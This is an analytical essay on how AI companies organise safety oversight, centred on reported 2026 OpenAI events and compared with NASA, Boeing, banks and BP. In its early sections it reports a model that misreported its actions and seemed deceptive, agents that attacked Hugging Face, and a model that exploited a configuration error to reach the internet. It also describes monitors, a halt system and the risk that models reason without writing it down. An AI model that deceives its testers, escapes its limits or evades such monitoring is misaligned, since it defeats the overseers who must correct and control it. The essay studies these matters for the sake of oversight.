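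OpenAI also faced outside pressure. Forty-two state attorneys general were already investigating its use of advertising and user data, and its internal policies. After the breach, House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding answers about rogue agents, and Hugging Face's chief executive called for laws requiring companies to disclose such attacks. By September, Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development, which would have made it very hard for him to release, later that month, a model his own staff had found deceptive. The coming share sale gave OpenAI reasons both to release the model and to hold it back, since investors like new products but dislike lawsuits.

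The information that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions had to come from the staff, because no outsider had access to the model. If OpenAI's testers had looked less carefully or softened their report, neither the attorneys general nor the House Democrats could have stopped the launch. The most likely explanation for what happened in September is that the breach raised the standard, the staff showed that the model fell short of it, and outside pressure made it harder for the leadership to ignore them. This is an inference from the order of events, and OpenAI has published nothing that would confirm it. To find out what the staff can do alone, we would need a similar test result in a year without a breach or outside pressure.

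### A review at every stage

OpenAI had another accident during these weeks. On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. One of the new monitors had detected the model contacting an outside chatbot, so the discovery did not depend on an employee being brave enough to report it.

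OpenAI then tried to make its emergency measures routine. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear operators use to justify a risk. OpenAI called this an aspiration and admitted that AI companies would struggle to match the rigour of those industries.

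By November OpenAI had turned the plan into a process, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on the 18th. The process divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use it for practical work) and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back because it needed more time.

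The review before internal deployment takes place while developers can still change the model and before employees use it for practical work. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, an article in the Russian outlet The Insider, reports that any work in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case. The software that runs the models must get permission from a central service, called Control Room, before it produces any output. If somebody orders a halt, the output stops within 35 seconds, and if Control Room breaks down, all requests fail until it works again.

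Control Room gives OpenAI a very good brake, but the company has been less precise about who may use it when people disagree. False alarms and obvious escapes are easy to judge, but it is harder to decide what to do when one reviewer finds a safety case convincing and another doesn't. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. That wording leaves room for a reviewer's manager to settle the disagreement before either body hears about it. If a company wants the advisory group to catch such cases, it has to specify which ones must go there, such as every case in which a reviewer dissents in writing.

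### Three dismissals

On 1 October, three days after announcing that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, researchers who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report that gives both sides.

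All three cared about being able to monitor a model's chain of thought, the private scratchpad where OpenAI's best models have, since late 2024, written out their reasoning before they answer. People and monitoring programs can read the scratchpad and sometimes catch a model planning to cheat. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper, with Wang as a co-author, urging companies to preserve this ability to monitor models. New designs threatened it by letting a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Such a model might be more capable, but its owners would know less about what it was doing.

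Balesni posted an outside researcher's proposal against these designs in an internal channel that included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. In August he and others at OpenAI wrote their own version, asking companies to agree not to build models whose scratchpads people couldn't read. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. His campaign seems to support integration, because he could question a model's basic design earlier and with more senior people than an outside critic could have. But we don't know whether he changed any model, because OpenAI keeps its designs secret.

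Korbak disagreed with his own side of the organisation. OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the breach, and Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said he warned internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made him METR's main technical contact.

Glaese's concern was ordinary. Anthropic, which gives METR staff much wider access, also tells its employees not to share model architectures with them. But the case shows the difficulty of her double role. As vice president of safety, she has reason to want a thorough investigation, and as vice president of research, she has reason to protect the designs. She settles that conflict alone, and her staff may never hear how she weighed the two. If two executives had held the posts, they would have had to argue it out, perhaps in front of Altman.

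On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too worried about an industry race towards models that nobody could monitor. OpenAI began an investigation into the leak. Its security staff questioned several people, including the three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher whose proposal Balesni had posted. About a week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

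Greenblatt's role helps explain why the two sides described the same messages so differently. He was then chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and METR had hired him as a contractor to help read the logs of the breach. Korbak could therefore see him as an auditor he was supposed to talk to. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators suspected him of being the source of a leak. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

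The table shows what the researchers say OpenAI told them and how they answer. It draws on the Wall Street Journal's report and on the researchers' public posts, as reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and by The Indian Express (2026).

| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job. OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. |
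| **Balesni** | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and removed company secrets first. |
| **Wang** | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it. |

Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI fired them because of their safety work. OpenAI rejects this. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its rules on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach. In a public note on 9 October, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not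 the only reason for the dismissals. In Wang's case, she said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it did object to.

Neither account is absurd. OpenAI has a right to protect its designs, and a leak about a technique that makes models harder to monitor might encourage rivals to copy it. Companies also have good reasons not to publish their case against individual employees. But the people OpenAI dismissed had spent months pressing it on two sensitive subjects, and they say it fired them without a written explanation. Balesni himself wrote that part of him hoped for a less sinister explanation, a badly run investigation mixed with "paranoia and lack of sleep", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

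It would be easier to decide between the accounts if OpenAI gave the board's committee its written findings and the committee said whether it agreed with them. It would also help to know what the company's rules on Signal were at the time, and whether it had tolerated disappearing messages among staff who never argued about monitoring. According to Financial Express, the researchers' letter said the company was still writing internal rules while it investigated the breach. If so, Korbak may have broken a rule in the October version of the policy that nobody had given him in August.

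Whoever is right, an employee who hears that three colleagues lost their jobs after talking to outside safety researchers, and who can't find out what they did wrong, will assume that such conversations are dangerous. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the volunteer's dilemma predicts the same thing. OpenAI says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. To persuade its staff, it would probably have to tell them which conversations are allowed.

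A different reporting line might not have helped the three. OpenAI's head of safety told Korbak that the company no longer trusted him, and a separate safety department with its own chief might have sided with the security staff in the same way. The three had no one outside the management chain who could examine the decision before it took effect. Afterwards they wrote to the board, its Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, asking OpenAI to preserve monitoring and keep its promise to admit outside assessors. The research leaders replied publicly the next day.

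OpenAI signed up four outside assessors in November, including METR. But an employee who isn't on an approved list can't have a substantive conversation with at least one of them, Apollo Research, unless the assessors involve OpenAI first, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### David Robinson's resignation

Soon after the dismissals, David Robinson resigned and explained why in an Atlantic article titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express, he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches during his three and a half years at the company. He had helped write the rule that required protection for Astra during its development.

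Robinson objected to OpenAI's general approach of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when something goes wrong, which the company calls iterative deployment. He thought this came from the "unimpeded optimism" (quoted in Mint) of people who had succeeded by being extremely confident. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote. He wanted AI companies to draw more on other fields' safety expertise and adopt safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. He also wanted new science to ensure that much more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds them.

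OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it did so several times in 2026. This doesn't fully answer Robinson's point, because the August pause came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and the September pause came after a model had found a way onto the internet. He wanted the company to test those barriers properly before relying on them. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision answers him better, since OpenAI stopped that model before it reached any customer.

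His essay is hard to place in the argument over reporting lines. In the passages newspapers quoted, he blamed the culture of the whole company, and he neither asked for a separate safety department nor described a launch he had tried and failed to stop. His job may partly explain this, since whoever writes the safety report for a launch sees every problem the company has found, usually when there is least time to act on it.

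In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar complaint in a lawsuit against OpenAI. He alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and that the cause was an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, the court may be able to compel OpenAI to produce records that outsiders lack, including those showing who argued against a launch or a training run in 2026 and what their managers replied.

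## What independent reporting lines achieved at NASA, at Boeing and in banks

OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in the same month that its agents broke into Hugging Face, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the new reporting line from the effect of the emergency. NASA, Boeing and many large banks made the opposite change, giving their safety or risk specialists more independence from the people responsible for schedules and profits. Accident investigators, auditors and economists then studied the results, in NASA's case for decades.

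### The safety staff nobody invited

On 27 January 1986, NASA managers held a conference call with engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, about whether to launch Challenger the next day in unusually cold weather. NASA went ahead with the launch, and hot gas escaped through a booster joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

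The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch. The team that made the key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either. In many hours of testimony, no witness mentioned the safety staff, and the commission titled its chapter about them "The Silent Safety Program".

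NASA's reporting lines were part of the explanation. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance answered to the director who oversaw hardware development. At the Kennedy Space Center, most of the safety groups answered to the supervisors who had to get the shuttle ready to fly. NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety, but only two of his 20 staff worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality. One spent a quarter of his time on this and the other a tenth.

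Engineers had been seeing warning signs in the O-rings for two years. In the first nine shuttle flights, they found one problem with the O-rings in these joints. From the tenth flight to the 25th, which was Challenger's last, more than half the flights had one. Wiley Bunn, the head of reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, told the commission that his staff had the data but had not put it together. If they had, he said, it "just jumps off the page at you".

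Bunn's admission weakens the case that the reporting line was to blame, because his staff could have drawn a chart without anyone's permission. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center, where the shuttle programme was managed, proposed the change that freed Marshall from reporting most flight safety problems to Johnson. NASA was also cutting safety staff at Marshall while it flew more often. A more independent safety office might have resisted the cuts, but the commission could not show that independence alone would have saved Challenger.

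### Safety staff on the programme's payroll

The commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, and be independent of the programmes. NASA created an office at headquarters in July 1986, but its head had no direct authority over the safety staff at the space centres, and the programmes still funded those staff. In 1990 Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, told NASA to fund these staff centrally, but it did not.

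Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes in detail how NASA's safety staff depended on the people they checked.

In its first briefings to the board, NASA said that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble, which is a strong version of "safety is everyone's job". The board concluded that this account "did not reflect reality". NASA's policy made programme managers responsible for safety and let them organise it as they liked. The shuttle's programme manager had a safety staff of one and bought further help from the safety offices at the space centres, and could buy less when the programme was short of money. The safety experts knew that the programme's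 payments kept them employed.

One official at Johnson held four overlapping roles, including chief of the centre's shuttle safety division, safety adviser to the programme manager, and head of the pre-launch safety assessment on behalf of headquarters. He was therefore expected to give an independent view of his own work.

The board thought this meant safety staff in meetings could only approve the programme's analysis without checking it or argue against people who nearly always had more information. Approving without checking is the rubber stamp in Aghion and Tirole's model. It happened here because safety staff couldn't pay for their own analysis, so they learned the facts from the people they were supposed to overrule.

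During Columbia's flight, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit to see what damage the foam had done. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. Safety staff were on that team, on the team that managed the mission, and in the room where engineers evaluated problems, but they were largely silent in all three. By 2003 NASA had corrected the most conspicuous fault of 1986 by including safety staff in the meetings, but it had not given them their own money or analysts.

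### Who may grant an exception

The board recommended that the safety office at headquarters control the shuttle's whole safety staff and have its own funds. More unusually, it also recommended a separate engineering authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority would be responsible for the technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, check independently that a shuttle was ready to launch, and have sole power to grant waivers.

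A waiver is permission to fly with something that does not meet a requirement. If the shuttle's fuel tank sheds foam and the rules forbid it, NASA must either redesign the tank or have somebody sign a waiver. If that person has also promised a launch date, signing is the easier choice. By 2003 the shuttle was flying with 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure would destroy it and kill the crew. More than a third of these had not been reviewed in ten years.

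The board took the idea largely from the US Navy. Naval Reactors, the organisation Admiral Rickover built, and SUBSAFE, a programme the Navy started after it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963, both keep authority over technical requirements away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. In Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the requirements are responsible for safety, and the board stressed that the Navy did not simply hand it to inspectors. These engineers had the independent reporting line and were also the experts on the product, which answers a common complaint that separate safety teams know too little about it.

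Naval Reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force before launch. The rockets it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These records are impressive, but independence may not fully explain them. Military and commercial rockets are different machines with different customers. The Navy's programmes had other advantages, such as directors who serve at least eight years and relative protection from budget cuts. The board chose its three organisations because they had done well, and did not look for independent safety bodies that had failed.

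### How NASA built it and then rebuilt it

In 2005 NASA's chief engineer began giving "warrants" to individual experts, each responsible for one engineering discipline or one system, such as the shuttle's propulsion. Warrant holders set technical requirements and approved exceptions. They did not report to programme managers, and they charged their time to a central fund. If a warrant holder and a programme manager disagreed about safety, either could take the dispute to headquarters.

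This version lasted about a year. Michael Griffin, who had become administrator in 2005, moved the authority from warrant holders to the space centres' existing engineering departments and each project's chief engineer. Programme managers kept control of cost and schedule, the engineers were responsible for the requirements for safe operation, and the safety offices checked that the programme had met them. The three reporting lines met only in the administrator's office. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* lists three such authorities, for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine, and presents the system as fulfilling the Columbia board's recommendation.

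Griffin's version gave the authority to engineers who were doing the work, which made it better informed and easier to run. It also made departments that work for the programmes every day responsible for saying no to them. Whether those departments are still independent depends on who pays them, and NASA kept separate funding for this role.

### Two votes against Discovery

The new arrangement was soon tested, in June 2006, when NASA reviewed whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to launch on 1 July. Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, both voted "no go". They were worried that foam on the fuel tank's ice-frost ramps could break off and cause catastrophic damage. Discovery would be the first shuttle to fly with a system that NASA formally classed as an "unacceptable risk", according to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood,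 2006).

Griffin decided to launch anyway. "I do not see this as being a crew loss situation," he said, as quoted in *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*. He argued that if foam hit the shuttle on the way up, the crew would still reach orbit, where NASA could look for damage and then choose between a repair, a rescue flight and a longer stay in orbit. O'Connor and Scolese told reporters that they could accept the decision. Their votes concerned the danger to the shuttle, and the astronauts could take refuge on the International Space Station, as the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reported. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

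A safe landing doesn't show that Griffin was right, since NASA had also landed safely after many earlier foam strikes. But the process differed sharply from 1986. The two officials had looked at the evidence themselves, voted against the launch and kept their jobs. Griffin had to overrule them by name and explain his reasons to the press. Their independence did not give them a veto. A 2002 task force had suggested something closer to one, a separate safety body holding one of three "keys" NASA would need for any launch.

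NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after Columbia and lost none of them, but this is limited evidence that the shuttle had become safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been (111/113)²², or about two in three. NASA also redesigned the tank and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so any improvement in safety would have several possible causes.

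### How the roles drifted back together

NASA has repeatedly had to restore the independence of its oversight. In its new Moon programmes, some officials managed engineering or safety while also holding the technical authority that was supposed to check that work. GAO's *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017) warned that this exposed them to the cost and schedule pressures that the Columbia board had described. Officials told GAO that the arrangement saved money and was more efficient. NASA replied that its people understood the dual roles and had made them work, but it also expected more urgent technical problems as testing began. It separated the jobs in engineering in February 2018 and in safety in March 2019.

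Meanwhile, NASA was reviewing the whole system. The review team initially recommended narrowing the scope of technical authority. After hearing from the space centres and other offices, senior managers decided in April 2018 to keep both its scope and its independent funding (NASA, *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive*, 2018). They also ordered better training for staff in how to escalate a dissenting opinion, which suggests that some employees did not know how.

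Other checks at NASA have weakened since. Standing review boards, which are panels of experts, assess projects at their main milestones. NASA had handed control of this process to the mission directorates, the divisions that run the projects. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2025) found that this left a gap in oversight and created a potential conflict of interest. The directorates documented the process poorly and carried out some important steps late or not at all.

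The most serious recent case is Boeing's Starliner capsule, which lost some of its ability to manoeuvre as it carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned months later in a SpaceX capsule. In February 2026 NASA published an independent team's report on the flight, and the administrator, Jared Isaacman, admitted that the agency's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. The investigators also found that leaders had been "overly risk-tolerant", according to Michigan Public (2026).

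NASA had lost two shuttles and had written the separation of programme and technical authority into its rules, yet it let a programme's goals distort its engineering judgement. The rules may have helped all the same. NASA refused to bring the crew back in a capsule it did not trust, though nobody can say whether it would have been as cautious without a technical authority. The empty capsule landed safely, so the astronauts might well have survived the trip, but NASA could not be sure of that beforehand. NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer* still describes the separation of the two roles as part of how the agency governs itself. But the episode is evidence that an independent reporting line can remain in the rules while leaders' enthusiasm for a goal influences everybody, including the people on that line.

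### Boeing's engineers

Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Many of Boeing's engineers answered to the managers of the business units and aircraft programmes they worked on, who were responsible for cost and delivery. Some of these engineers also did certification work on behalf of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX.

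In September 2019 Boeing announced that engineers throughout the company would report to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. It also set up a Product and Services Safety organisation to review safety across the company and investigate complaints of undue pressure. Its head reported to both the chief engineer and a new board committee. Most engineers kept working on the same aircraft but under different managers, much as the Columbia board had wanted for the shuttle's engineers.

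Congress had meanwhile ordered the FAA to appoint a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, and made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found that the new structure had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with or retaliate against employees who did certification work, which is the best evidence that the reform did some good.

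The panel also found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. The reorganisation had changed whom engineers reported to but left some decisions that matter to them with other managers. A certification engineer who reports to the chief engineer has gained little if a programme manager she has annoyed helps decide when she is furloughed.

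The panel also described a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety. Boeing's new safety procedures were complicated and changed so often that they confused staff. Four years after the reorganisation, the company had a safety organisation, a board committee and a lot of paperwork, but many employees did not know how these were supposed to work.

In January 2024, a few weeks before the panel reported, the cover over an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. The mistake happened in production and had little to do with whom the design engineers reported to. Boeing is a large company, and changing the engineers' reporting line left many others unchanged.

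### Three studies of risk officers

NASA and Boeing are single cases, and each changed several things at once. Banks are easier to compare, because there are many of them and they publish figures. From the 1990s, many appointed a chief risk officer, an executive whose job is to measure the bank's exposure to losses and keep it within limits. Some of these officers had great influence and others had little more than the title.

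In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at about 70 large American bank holding companies. It included such things as whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that officer was compared with other executives, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. They compared the index with tail risk, which is how badly a bank's shares did on the worst days of the year.

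A year earlier, in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid had compared how banks' shares and profits held up in 2007 and 2008 depending on whether the risk officer reported to the board of directors or to the chief executive. Of the three studies, theirs comes closest to isolating the effect of the reporting line.

The sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017). They followed large American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those which appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that later did so much damage.

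| | Ellul and Yerramilli | Aebi, Sabato and Schmid | Pernell, Jung and Dobbin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Banks studied** | Some 70 large US bank holding companies, 1995 to 2010 | A few hundred US banks in the crisis of 2007–2008 | About 150 large US banks, 1995 to 2010 |
| **What differed between banks** | Strength and independence of the risk function | Whether the risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive | Whether the bank had appointed a risk officer |
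| **Outcome measured** | Losses on the shares' worst days | Share returns and return on equity | Holdings of new derivatives |
| **Result** | Stronger function, lower tail risk | Reporting to the board, smaller losses | Appointment, more derivatives |

The three outcomes have no common unit, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared, and the direction of each matters more here. In banks, giving somebody responsibility for risk was associated with more risk. That complicates any simple lesson from Dobbin's earlier work on diversity in 708 workplaces, which found that giving somebody responsibility was the most effective measure.

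### How an officer can increase the risk

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin offer two explanations. The first is that their profession had taught risk officers to seek the best return for a given amount of risk, and many encouraged the use of derivatives because they saw them as a clever way to pass risk on to others. The second is licensing, in which traders and their managers felt less need to restrain themselves once the bank had an expert in charge of risk. Juran had seen a similar effect in factories when inspectors took over quality.

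Licensing can explain all three findings, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a bank has no risk officer, and the head of a trading desk could hold $100 million of risky derivatives. He worries about ruining the bank, so he stops at $60 million. The bank then appoints a risk officer. The head of the desk now thinks worrying is her job and asks for the full $100 million. If she is junior and knows only what he tells her, she may cut the request by 10%, leaving the bank with $90 million, 50% more than before. If she has her own analysts and can take a dispute to the board, she may cut it to $40 million.

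In this example, comparing banks with and without an officer would mostly show holdings rising from 60 to 90, while comparing weak officers with strong ones would show them falling from 90 to 40. The officer must block more than 40% of what the desk asks for before the bank is any safer than it would be without one. A weak safety department may therefore be worse than none, which is roughly what Musk claimed when he defended xAI. But abolishing the post is still the wrong response, because a company can strengthen it instead, which in this example would bring holdings down to 40 rather than 60.

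The studies did not test this combined explanation, and their findings may differ for more ordinary reasons. Holding more derivatives does not necessarily mean taking more risk, because banks also use them to protect themselves against losses. Banks that lose less in a crisis may also have made smaller profits in the boom before it.

### The cautious bank problem

A more serious difficulty is that cautious banks may choose strong risk functions because they are cautious. A bank whose directors hate losing money will hire a strong risk officer, have her report to the board, and refuse to buy exotic securities. It would have refused them with a weak officer too. In that case, the officer's standing reflects the bank's caution and has no effect of its own.

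Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank's risk with the strength of its risk function in an earlier year, and followed the same banks over time. This accounts for banks that are always cautious, but not for banks that become cautious. After a bad year, for example, a new chief executive might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same month. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid allowed for other differences in how the banks were governed, but their result is more exposed to this problem because they studied a single crisis and mainly compared different banks with each other.

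Pernell, Jung and Dobbin's study may be biased in the opposite direction. A bank that has already decided to expand in derivatives has good reason to appoint a risk officer first, if only to reassure regulators. The appointment would then predict the growth in derivatives without causing it.

A better test would compare banks whose reporting lines were changed by something outside their control with similar banks whose reporting lines stayed the same. In 2014 the Federal Reserve adopted a rule that requires chief risk officers at large bank holding companies to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Regulators were evidently persuaded that risk officers should have a route to the board, but because the rule covers every large bank, researchers have few similar banks to compare them with.

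In the bank studies, banks whose risk officer had standing and a line to the board did better in a crisis, though some of the difference probably comes from the banks' own caution. Appointing a risk officer without that standing and access can't be relied on to provide even part of the benefit.

### What an AI company could copy

The Columbia board's complaint about money also applies to computing power. A safety team that must ask the research division for chips depends on the people it examines, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found. A company could give its safety staff a fixed allocation that the research division can't reduce, which would require no regulator or new science.

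It could also copy the rule on waivers. AI companies' safety frameworks set conditions that a model must meet before release, and sooner or later a model will narrowly miss one in launch week. Someone with no responsibility for the launch should decide whether to grant an exception, and should keep a list of all exceptions. If the list grows from three to thirty in a year, the board can see that exceptions are becoming much more common, which it could not see from any single launch review.

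Boeing's experience suggests checking who sets the safety staff's pay and who ranks them when the company cuts jobs, whatever the organization chart shows. NASA's experience suggests repeating the check every few years. Two officials there held conflicting jobs barely a decade after an accident board had condemned the practice, and it took an outside auditor to get the jobs separated. At OpenAI, the combination of the two roles is public because it appears in Mia Glaese's title.

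### What doesn't carry over

NASA, Boeing and the banks mostly knew which dangers they faced. The shuttle's engineers had a list of more than 5,000 critical items, and both foam and O-rings had already caused trouble on earlier flights. An independent authority can insist that a programme deal with a listed danger, but it helps much less with one that nobody has listed, such as a new way for an AI model to mislead its testers. The first person to notice that kind of danger will probably be someone working on the model.

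The checkers in these industries also had settled methods. After the accident, the Columbia board tested the wing panels by firing foam at them, which left a hole that everyone could see. An independent AI safety group can get a reassuring result from a deception test because the model recognised the test. When a company has no agreed way to measure a hazard, giving the group more independence won't help its members work out what to look for, and it may cut them off from the builders who have the best guesses. The Navy dealt with this by making the product's own experts independent. AI companies could try this, but few of their people know a frontier model that well, and most of those who do are building the next one.

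Outsiders with legal powers also prompted nearly every change described here. Congress ordered the review of Boeing, auditors pressed NASA, and the Federal Reserve wrote the rule on risk officers. An accident board could demand NASA's emails and publish them. Nuclear regulators go further and station resident inspectors at the plants. AI companies have mostly designed their own reporting lines and can change them quickly, as several have.

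Lastly, some people who check safety get their authority from outside their employer. Boeing's certification staff act for the FAA, and the law gives that role some protection, though Boeing still influences their pay. A safety researcher at an AI company has no licence that a professional body could revoke if she approved something dangerous, and no regulator would ask why the company had removed her. If she refuses to sign, the company can ask any colleague the manager trusts to sign instead, whatever their qualifications.

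## Safety staff who sit inside a team but report outside it

An AI company can't license its safety researchers, but it can make sure that a researcher who refuses to sign off doesn't report to the manager who wants her signature. She can work in the post-training team while someone outside it decides her assignments, her pay and who may sign in her place. NASA's technical authority is a version of this arrangement, in which engineers work on a project but don't report to its manager.

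The arrangement could help because someone must first notice a fault and then tell a person who can act on it. Suppose a researcher on the post-training team notices 80% of serious faults but reports only 40% of those to anyone above her manager, who decides her promotion. Executives learn of 32% of the faults. A reviewer in a separate department reports 90% of the faults she notices but is too far from the work to notice more than 30%, so executives learn of 27%. If a researcher who sits with the team and reports elsewhere notices 70% and reports 80% of those, executives learn of 56%.

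These numbers are invented, and they assume that the team talks freely to someone who reports elsewhere. In one version of Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate hides what he knows from a superior who is likely to overrule him. If post-training engineers do the same and she notices only 35% of the faults, executives hear about 28%, and the company gains almost nothing from the arrangement.

### Six plastics firms

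The management scholars Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch studied a similar tension in *Differentiation and Integration in Complex Organizations* (1967). They compared six American plastics firms, in an industry whose products and methods were changing quickly. They asked managers in sales, production and research about their goals, how far ahead they looked, how they dealt with colleagues and how formal their department was. A production manager might think about this week's costs, while a researcher might think about a material that would sell in five years. Lawrence and Lorsch called these differences differentiation, and used integration to mean how well the departments cooperated on work that needed all of them.

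The more departments differed, the less well they usually cooperated. But in the most successful firms, departments differed sharply and still cooperated closely. People whose job was to connect the departments did much of the coordinating. In the successful firms, they understood each side's way of thinking, had influence because colleagues respected their knowledge, and believed the company judged them on how the whole product did. When departments disagreed, managers tended to argue the matter out instead of smoothing it over.

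Executives who say they are integrating safety often mean that they are merging departments. The successful firms that Lawrence and Lorsch first studied integrated their departments without merging them, and kept the specialists' separate outlook because they needed it. Lawrence and Lorsch later added food and container companies to the study. The container business changed little from year to year, and the successful firm's departments were more alike, so the case for keeping specialists distinct is strongest in uncertain businesses, which surely include frontier AI.

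Six firms are a small sample, and the researchers measured commercial success. Their go-betweens also helped products reach the market, and cooperation is easier when everyone wants a product to launch. A safety researcher sometimes has to stop a launch.

### BP's engineers after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while finishing a well for BP. Eleven people died, and the well leaked oil for nearly three months. On the morning of the explosion, BP's team sent home contractors who were on the rig to test the cement sealing the well. The test would have cost about $128,000.

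That September Bob Dudley, who was about to become chief executive, announced a Safety and Operational Risk function under Mark Bly, the leader of BP's internal investigation. Bly would report to Dudley. The function would place its own experts in BP's operating units, including refineries and exploration projects, to check that everyone followed common standards. BP gave them the right to intervene in all its technical activities.

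On a rig like Deepwater Horizon, a safety specialist of this kind could have joined the discussion about whether to run the cement test. She would have known the test's cost and the pressure readings, and the manager paying for the rig's time would not have set her salary. She might still have agreed to skip the test, because the cement job had appeared to go well. Working inside the team and reporting outside it gives a specialist a chance to object, but she also has to recognise the danger.

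BP's record improved afterwards. Its tier 1 process safety events, the most serious leaks of oil, gas and chemicals, fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. The new function doesn't explain the whole drop. BP sold tens of billions of dollars' worth of assets to pay for the spill, including the Texas City refinery, where an explosion had killed 15 workers in 2005, and fewer plants mean fewer leaks. BP also based bonuses for the last quarter of 2010 on safety alone. A count of how often the embedded experts stopped something, and how often their own managers backed them, would be better evidence.

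### Microsoft's deputy security chiefs

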